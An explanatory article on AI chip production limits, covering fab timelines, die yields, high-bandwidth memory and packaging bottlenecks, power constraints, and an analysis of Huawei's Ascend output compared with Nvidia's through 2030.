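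A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or add material, and the factory (or "fab") repeats this for dozens of layers. The finest layers of leading chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Older machines can print features almost as small by exposing a layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors.

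A process node is a generation of this technology, with a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm". A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, though it no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90% of the world's manufacturing at advanced nodes. Its closest rivals are Samsung and Intel.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to start mass production, according to the news site Focus Taiwan. A fab begun today would reach mass production between 2029 and 2031. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new node, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new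 capacity and equipment in 2026, but more money does little to shorten these times. The supply of lithography machines doesn't seem to be limiting production yet, since TSMC books its tools well in advance and foresees no bottleneck in its expansion plans.

### Why large chips are harder to make

When a wafer is finished, the manufacturer tests the individual chips on it, called dies, cuts them apart and discards the bad ones. Specks of dust and printing errors land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. If a die has on average (area × defect density) defects, the chance that it has none is

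share of good dies = e^(−area × defect density).

An H100 die covers about 8 square centimetres, and a phone processor covers about 1. A wafer has room for roughly 64 H100 dies or 640 phone processors. Chipmakers rarely publish their defect densities, so the values below are illustrative.

| Defects per cm² | Good large dies (8 cm²) | Large dies per wafer | Good small dies (1 cm²) | Small dies per wafer |
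|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 29 | 90% | 579 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 6 | 74% | 474 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1 | 61% | 388 |

Tripling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.3 defects per square centimetre reduces a phone-chip maker's output by less than a fifth, but it reduces an AI-chip maker's output by four-fifths. A mature process at 0.1 would produce five times as many working large dies per wafer as a newer one at 0.3. Each die from the newer process would have to be five times as fast to make up for this, and no single step between nodes brings a gain of that size. A mature process can therefore be worth much more for AI than its node name suggests. Experience with a process can also carry over to new sites. In January, TSMC (2026) said that the defect density at its Arizona fab was almost equal to Taiwan's.

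The formula underestimates how many real AI chips are usable, because designers include spare processing blocks so that faulty ones can be switched off. They can also divide a large chip into smaller dies. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, eight small dies waste about 10% of their silicon, compared with 55% for one large die, but the small dies then have to be joined together.

### Memory, packaging and assembly

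High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory dies. Only SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in large quantities. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, according to SemiAnalysis estimates in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), and the next generation, HBM4, may take nearly four times as much. Memory makers can convert ordinary production lines to HBM, but they then make much less memory for phones and computers. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because new memory fabs, like TSMC's logic fabs, are slow to build and the newest processes are difficult.

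Advanced packaging joins the memory to the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring called an interposer. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC does most of this work too, but it can add packaging capacity faster than it can build wafer fabs. According to trade-press figures collected by Epoch AI, its CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia is also paying other firms to expand. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and further investments in the billions at Amkor's competitor SPIL.

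Companies such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the packaged chips into servers and racks, which is comparatively quick. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that large cloud companies got Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. The racks also need a building with cooling and enough electricity, which can take much longer to provide than the racks.

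### Packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of logic wafers, packaging and HBM went to the four largest designers of AI chips in 2025. It put the supply of 3 to 5 nm logic wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million, by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by estimated wafer prices and scaling the result up to include TSMC's rivals. It estimated CoWoS packaging capacity at about 600,000 wafers and the HBM market at $31.6 billion.

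To estimate demand, Epoch AI started with the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had sold, and added the growth in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then calculated how many wafers and how much memory those chips had needed, using their die sizes, yields and memory capacities. It also had to account for production lead times, because a chip that ships at the end of December needs a logic die from early September and packaging from early November. Many inputs were uncertain, so Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

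The four companies used over 90% of the packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of the advanced logic wafers. If they had wanted more logic dies, they could have outbid phone and computer makers for some of the other 88%. They could not do the same for packaging or HBM, because they were already buying nearly all of it. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, had limited production.

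A high share doesn't prove that there was a shortage, though. Hardly anything except AI chips uses CoWoS or HBM, so AI companies would buy most of both even if supply were plentiful. Epoch AI's conclusion also depends on evidence that suppliers had sold out, and there is more such evidence for memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. That bottleneck eased as TSMC expanded, and the four companies' share of CoWoS fell to 80–85%. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were using nearly all the HBM, and all three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out.

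American export controls had by then removed Chinese buyers from the HBM market, but demand from the four American designers grew fast enough to absorb the supply. These companies were making more chips, and newer models such as Nvidia's B300 carry much more memory. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

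### What limits production in late 2026

Logic wafers have become harder to get. In 2026, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving their main AI chips to TSMC's 3 nm node. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take just under 60% of that node's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At those shares, AI companies could increase their supply by about two-thirds in 2026 if they outbid every other customer, but by only a sixth in 2027. Weak phone sales have helped for now. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones would be enough to make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

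New fabs will not ease the shortage in 2026. According to the research firm TrendForce, TSMC planned to start 3 nm production at new fabs in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona later that year and in Japan in 2028. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that in October TSMC announced another fab in Taiwan, planned for the first half of 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs.

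Packaging has also remained tight. In July, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so short that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing method because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC. By October, TSMC sounded less worried. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company described demand for CoWoS packaging as strong and promised enough capacity to meet it.

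Memory makers describe a more severe shortage. On a call in October, SK hynix said that its ordinary memory and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*, 2026). It also said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026).

These companies benefit when investors believe demand is endless, and their customers have reasons to exaggerate too. A buyer that expects to receive half of what it orders may order twice what it needs. Wei told analysts that he believed each of his customers individually, but "all the truth together is not a truth." SK hynix takes deposits on its long-term contracts, which should discourage some over-ordering, but those contracts cover only part of the volume it calls sold out.

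Customers' use of the memory they get is better evidence. SK hynix says that some are switching from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of 8, which yields 50% more stacks from the same number of dies, so that they can build more accelerators from a limited supply. They would be unlikely to accept less memory per stack unless they expected logic dies and packaging to go unused otherwise. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers also suggest that memory is the scarcest input. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late October, mainly because of multiyear memory purchases, though higher memory prices may explain part of the rise.

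Memory is probably the tightest limit in late 2026, but the supply of 3 nm wafers must be nearly as tight. If HBM production suddenly doubled, chip designers would soon run short of logic dies.

### Is electricity the real limit?

Many people in the industry would say that power matters more than any of these components. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre and finds that the time needed to get it running affects its value more than any other factor they considered. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. They estimate that a typical large project takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany, excluding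 the initial work of finding land and getting planning permission.

But cloud companies told TSMC in January that its chips were the bottleneck, and that they had started arranging their power five or six years earlier. TSMC doesn't want to build fabs for chips that end up in storage, so it has since sent teams to the United States to check data-centre construction and power supplies. It says the results have been good so far, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026).

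The two accounts are compatible. A company without a powered site can't use new chips, but another company that has one will buy them instead. Electricity then determines who installs the chips and where, while chip production determines how many are installed worldwide. Construction times also suggest that chip production limits the total, since a data centre in the United States takes about two years to build and a fab takes three to five. Electricity could become the limit if suitable sites run out, because new transmission lines typically take about ten years and new American power plants have waited around five to connect to the grid.

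### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that GPU production would grow by 30% to 100% a year through 2030, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In its median projection, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalent chips by 2030, within a range of 20 million to 400 million. The median would be enough for a single training run of 9×10^29 FLOP.

Those figures cover only one developer's training run. Epoch AI assumed that a leading developer would own 10% to 40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of its chips for training. If it owned 25%, the midpoint of that range, the run would use a fifth of the world's chips, so the median projection implies a world total of about 500 million H100e.

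The industry is ahead of that path. Starting from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the total would need to grow 1.9-fold a year to reach 500 million by the end of 2030. It tripled in 2025, and even at 2.5-fold a year it would reach 500 million in the middle of 2029. Several of the assumptions behind the forecast were too low:

| | 2024 forecast or assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
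| CoWoS capacity, end of 2024 | 33,000–35,000 wafers a month | 35,000–40,000 |
| CoWoS growth in 2025 | 60%, from TSMC's plans | about 87% |
| Annual HBM growth | 45–60% | 94% in 2025, by value |
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | about 20% | 12% of 3–5 nm in 2025, just under 60% of 3 nm in 2026 |

The HBM comparison is rough because part of the growth in value came from higher prices and more expensive products. The wafer share matters more for the forecast. Epoch AI considered it plausible that AI chips would come to dominate TSMC's best nodes, but left this out of its main projection. As an upper bound, it calculated that the largest training run could be about ten times larger, at 10^30 to 2×10^31 FLOP, if all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below went to GPUs. The industry has already started to move towards that bound.

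Epoch AI also expected power to become a limit before chip production did. So far the reverse has happened, but the forecast was for 2030 and may still prove right. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200 systems, 500 million H100e would draw about 410 gigawatts, close to the 477 gigawatts the United States generated on average in 2023. If chips became three times as efficient, the same computing power would still need nearly 140 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity of all American data centres in 2024.

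If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 28% a year, as it did on average between 2010 and 2024, the electricity supply must almost double every year. This looks possible for 2027, because SK hynix expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double. Doubling the supply every year until 2030 would require about 16 times as much power as in 2026, which seems much harder.

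### Can more chips replace better ones?

A newer node lets a chip do more work with the same silicon and electricity. TSMC says that A14, due in 2028, will use 25–30% less power than its current 2 nm node at the same speed, or run 10–15% faster on the same power, and will fit nearly 20% more circuitry onto the same area. A company limited to 2 nm could therefore match a set of A14 chips with about 20% more silicon and 33–43% more electricity.

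The disadvantage compounds over several generations. If each new node cut power use by 25–30%, a chip three nodes behind would need 2.4 to 2.9 times as much electricity for the same work. If each node also increased density by 20%, the older chip would need about 1.7 times as much silicon, and more if the nodes it missed included some of the older ones, which generally brought larger gains.

Better design can offset part of this. Nvidia makes its Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related versions of 5 nm technology, yet Blackwell systems provide about 75% more H100e per megawatt. Blackwell also uses larger packages that hold two big logic dies side by side, so one GPU can do more than a single die could.

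Packages are still growing. Their size is measured in reticles, the area a lithography machine can expose at one time, which is about 8.6 square centimetres. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC already makes CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles with yields above 98%, and plans packages of 14 reticles with up to 20 HBM stacks for 2028. Connections inside a package are much faster than those between servers, so one large package outperforms several small ones with the same total speed. But a 14-reticle package uses about 2.5 times as much interposer as a 5.5-reticle one, so the same packaging capacity produces fewer of them.

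The extra electricity is affordable if a company can get it. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of electricity lowers the value of an American data centre by about 4%. Using twice as much electricity would cost more than paying double the price for the same amount, because the site would also need more cooling and a larger grid connection. Extra logic dies are fairly cheap too. Epoch AI estimates that they made up only 13–14% of spending on AI chip components in 2024 and 2025, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%.

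Memory is harder to replace than advanced logic dies. A model's parameters take up the same amount of memory whichever process node the logic dies are made on, and generating text still requires reading them quickly. Spreading the work over more chips also lowers utilisation in large training runs. A country with plenty of electricity and older fabs could make up for much of its disadvantage in logic dies, but it would still need high-bandwidth memory, and the three companies that make nearly all of it have little left to sell.

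## How many AI chips can China make without the most advanced factories?

China has ample electricity and older chip factories, but little legal access to foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells accelerators under the name Ascend. SMIC, the country's most advanced contract chipmaker, manufactures logic dies for Huawei, and the memory company CXMT is trying to supply the HBM. In a model of this supply chain published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e.

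A full year of Ascend production therefore has less computing power than the 1.1 million H100e projected for Colossus 2 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic production, with the rest coming from competitors such as Cambricon. Including those competitors would bring the total to roughly 1.1 million H100e, about the same as the projection for that one American site.

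### Where the 25-fold gap comes from

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is about 6.6 times as powerful (3.9 H100-equivalents against 0.59). Nvidia's chips therefore provide about 26 times as much total computing power, which Epoch AI describes as roughly 25 times.

Memory largely determines which chips Huawei can make. Multiplying Epoch AI's unit estimates by each chip's rating shows how the total breaks down:

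| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM acquired by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT have different memory but use the same logic dies, which have half the rated 8-bit speed of an H100. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory that probably resembles the kind in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second from HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, which, like training, depends less on memory bandwidth. Huawei saves HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers. Half the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate therefore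 contain no HBM.

Nobody outside Huawei knows exactly how many chips it makes. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated 805,000 for Huawei alone, close to Epoch AI's 800,000. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that Huawei's output would be under 3% of Nvidia's if it made one million chips in 2026, and about 4% if it made two million, which McGuire considered a very aggressive assumption.

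Epoch AI later estimated a chip count between those scenarios and a share of 3.8%, or 6% at the extreme of its confidence intervals. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't independently confirm the result because both analyses multiply uncertain chip counts by the speeds that Huawei and Nvidia advertise.

### Older machines and smaller dies

SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it prints fine features with repeated exposures on older machines. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects the gap to stay near twofold until 2030.

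A larger share of SMIC's dies also fail. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of its 7 nm dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. This probably explains why the Ascend 950's two logic dies are only about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in its predecessor, the 910C.

If SMIC's process left 0.3 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, the smaller die would have a 30% chance of having no defects, compared with 14% for the larger one. More small dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield about 43 good small dies or 11 good large ones. The smaller chips are slower, but together they would provide about two and a half times as much computing power.

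McGuire saw the slower chip as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make advanced AI chips at scale, and suggested that TSMC might have made most or even all of the earlier Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis were much less worried about SMIC, forecasting that it could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and would need only a small part of that for Ascend.

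A rough calculation supports them. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need 2.1 million logic dies. At 43 good dies per wafer, that is about 50,000 wafers a year, or 7% of SMIC's forecast capacity. SMIC may well find large dies hard to make, but even if the true defect density were high enough to double the number of wafers needed, SMIC could supply the dies by making fewer phone chips.

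### The foreign stockpile

Huawei relied largely on foreign parts for its AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers through a shell company. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix.

China also stocked up on HBM before American controls took full effect at the end of December 2024. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung delivered seven million in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

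Epoch AI's estimate of the memory left at the start of 2026 assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes, and used about 122 million on earlier chips, including packages that failed. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs if one package in five failed. Huawei can make another 150,000 because smuggled HBM went into some of its 2025 chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026.

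The 910C accounts for almost 40% of Huawei's computing power in the 2026 estimate, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile it depends on to run out during the year. To keep growing, Huawei must replace those chips as well as add new ones.

### CXMT's memory

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, but HBM is much harder to make. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In the model, XMC, a smaller Chinese company, adds a tenth as much, and Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it.

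In the model, a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when it was making much less HBM.

News since September suggests that even this may be optimistic. CXMT's yields on HBM3E, its most advanced HBM, are only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard. In late October, CXMT was still up to two months from limited production. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the supplier of the memory in its chips.

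The 950DT could use an older type of HBM, so these reports don't rule out Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, Bloomberg's sources expected total 950DT output in the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. That fits Epoch AI's total of 320,000.

Prices show how scarce the memory is. Epoch AI assumed that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and concluded it might offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, puts the price of a 950DT card above $37,000. At that price, the 950DT provides about half as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300, and less than a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic.

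### The case for a faster catch-up

*Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, an essay by the analyst Leon Liao, argues that comparisons of single chips miss Huawei's strategy, which is to join many weak chips into one large machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical links, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs. The Huawei system is faster on paper and has far more memory:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
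|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (10^15 operations/s) | 300 | 180 |
| HBM (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 chips, and the company has talked of clusters of 100,000. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems. These systems suit models that divide their parameters among many "experts" and use only a few for each token, because each chip needs to hold fewer experts and the system has more memory in total.

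But in the larger machine, distant chips have to share links, so performance depends on software keeping most traffic between nearby chips. Nvidia's 72 chips can all communicate at full speed at once. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well its network handles traffic on the shared links.

Building larger systems also doesn't increase the number of chips China can make. All 320,000 of the 950DT chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. McGuire calculated that, even with aggressive production, Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its much smaller rack systems. Huawei claims that customers have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384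 chips, 1,000 super-nodes would use 384,000 chips, which is compatible with the production estimates.

Cheaper electricity makes it easier for China to use inefficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's NVL72 for the same rated speed. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a national programme that moves data centres to western regions where power costs less. The efficiency gap may also be shrinking for inference. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) estimates that Huawei's 910C uses about three times as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, while the 950DT uses about the same amount as the GB300. Cheaper power and better efficiency don't give Huawei more memory, however.

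Better software could get more performance from the chips that Huawei does make. Its programming tools, CANN, are years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C achieved 60% of the performance of an H100, although its rated performance is nearly 80% of the H100's. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to fix these problems, and Huawei has sent its own engineers to help customers move their code. Each fix also benefits later customers. These fixes could plausibly recover much of the lost performance, but they could not close a 25-fold gap in rated computing power.

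Huawei is also bringing its next chips forward. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late in the year. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted there thinks the effective gap is narrowing through better packaging, networking and software. The ratings below come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, except those for the 950DT, which come from Epoch AI:

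| Chip | Planned date | 8-bit speed (10^15 operations/s) | H100e | 4-bit speed (10^15 operations/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 144 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 288 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 14 | 288 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28 | 384 |

Nvidia's Rubin does 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 17.5 times as many as the Ascend 950. If the 960DT arrives on its new schedule, the gap with Rubin will be less than ninefold. Somala and Bye's (2026) summary of Epoch AI's report, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, describes the planned improvement from the 950 to the 970 as sevenfold, which is true of 4-bit arithmetic. The gain is only 3.6-fold in 8-bit arithmetic, which matters more for current training and determines the H100e figure.

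Because SMIC's transistors will shrink so little, Huawei must get most of these gains from larger packages and from circuits designed for numbers with fewer bits. Its longer-term plan, called LogicFolding, is to stack logic dies. Huawei aims to use this to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It reports that its first stacked phone processor has 54% higher density and can either use 41% less power at a lower clock speed or reach a 13% higher maximum speed.

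AI chips will be harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and run much hotter. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. If two of these larger dies were stacked without testing, both would work in fewer than 2% of stacks. Huawei could avoid much of that waste by testing dies before bonding them, and China can still import machines for this kind of bonding. But Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip isn't due until 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies made with a much denser process.

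### Which assumptions would change the forecast

The 2026 estimate depends more on memory supply than on any assumption about SMIC. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps Nvidia's output at 23 million H100e.

| Assumption | Huawei's output (H100e) | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| CXMT and XMC supply no usable HBM | 760,000 | 3.3% |
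| CXMT and XMC support four times as many chips | 1,240,000 | 5.4% |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM count | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Chips with Chinese HBM and all 950PRs count | 500,000 | 2.2% |

The fourfold case roughly matches the model's result if CXMT had run at its year-end capacity throughout 2026 and its wafers had immediately become finished chips. This overstates what was possible, but even then Huawei would have reached only about a twentieth of Nvidia's output.

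Epoch AI's widely quoted finding that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 applies only to chips with Chinese HBM. It leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is also probably Chinese. Losing all foreign memory would hurt Huawei badly, but its output would stay above 1% of Nvidia's if customers wanted enough 950PRs. Patel and colleagues doubted that chips with slower memory would suit leading language models, but Huawei uses different chips for reading prompts and writing answers, which gives the slower ones a use.

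The reasons for the gap in HBM-based chips change by 2028:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Huawei's supply of memory catches up quickly, but Nvidia's chips do far more arithmetic per gigabyte. In the model, the 950DTs of 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory, less than the version in Huawei's roadmap. The 960DT is twice as fast but has three times as much memory, so the same supply of HBM would produce a third less rated computing power. Huawei's share is higher when measured by memory bandwidth, at 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because bandwidth has historically improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so Nvidia's lead of a few years gives it a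 smaller advantage in bandwidth.

Epoch AI's 2028 estimate assumes that the 960 is still Huawei's main chip. If the 970 replaced it throughout that year, each gigabyte of HBM would support 1.8 times as much computing power, and Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's to nearly 2%. Smuggling could raise it further. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which raises its output to about 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggling would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

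The outlook for 2030 is less certain. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese companies start two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12–18% of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028. Epoch AI assumed that the Ascend 980 would do 16×10^15 4-bit operations a second, and Huawei now promises 28×10^15. The higher figure doesn't raise the estimate in H100e, because the promised 8-bit speed is slightly below what Epoch AI's assumption implied.

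McGuire makes the same objection in stronger terms, calculating that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Both analyses are convincing about the size of the gap, but even 4% of Nvidia's output is a large amount of computing power. A 100-day training run using all 880,000 H100e from 2026 at 35% utilisation would perform 2.7×10^27 FLOP, about five times as much as Grok 4's training. No one will do this, because the chips will go to many customers and half of the chips are poorly suited to training.

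### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

A company can truthfully say it used Chinese chips to train a language model even if it used them only for the easier stages. Pretraining is the hardest stage to move to Chinese chips because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly for weeks. Much of post-training is easier to move because it consists of running copies of the model independently and scoring their answers.

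Until recently, Chinese chips played little role in training Chinese language models. Blablová and Rahman studied 130 Chinese models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Huawei has trained its own models on its Ascend chips, but the runs it has disclosed used only several thousand of them.

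DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. This is the clearest evidence that Huawei's ratings overstated what a developer could do with its chips at the time.

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026 and said that it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham's calculations from this figure suggest that the chips would be enough to serve much of DeepSeek's current demand and do much of its post-training. He found no proof that DeepSeek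 pretrained V4 on Huawei chips.

Liang reportedly equated those 16,000 chips with 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, where he estimates that a GB300 is about three times as productive as a 950DT. For training, he puts the ratio at eight or ten to one. Liang's figure comes from a leaked transcript and Cunningham's come from his own model, so none of them are measured results.

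Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, makes the strongest claim about pretraining. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The headline number exaggerates the size of the job, because LongCat uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token. With Meituan's 35 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives

6 × 4.8×10^10 × 3.5×10^13 ≈ 1.0×10^25 FLOP,

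or a fiftieth of Grok 4's training run.

Cunningham tested whether the claim was plausible. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and points to the older 910B or something similar. He estimates that the run would take about 33 days on 50,000 such chips, so the account is technically feasible, but nobody outside Meituan has verified it. The company hasn't disclosed how long the run took, what utilisation it achieved or how much time it lost to failures. Other organisations have tested the finished model and place it well below the leading systems.

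Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has completed a data centre designed for Chinese processors, according to Outlook Business. That doesn't establish which chips Z.ai used at each stage of training GLM.

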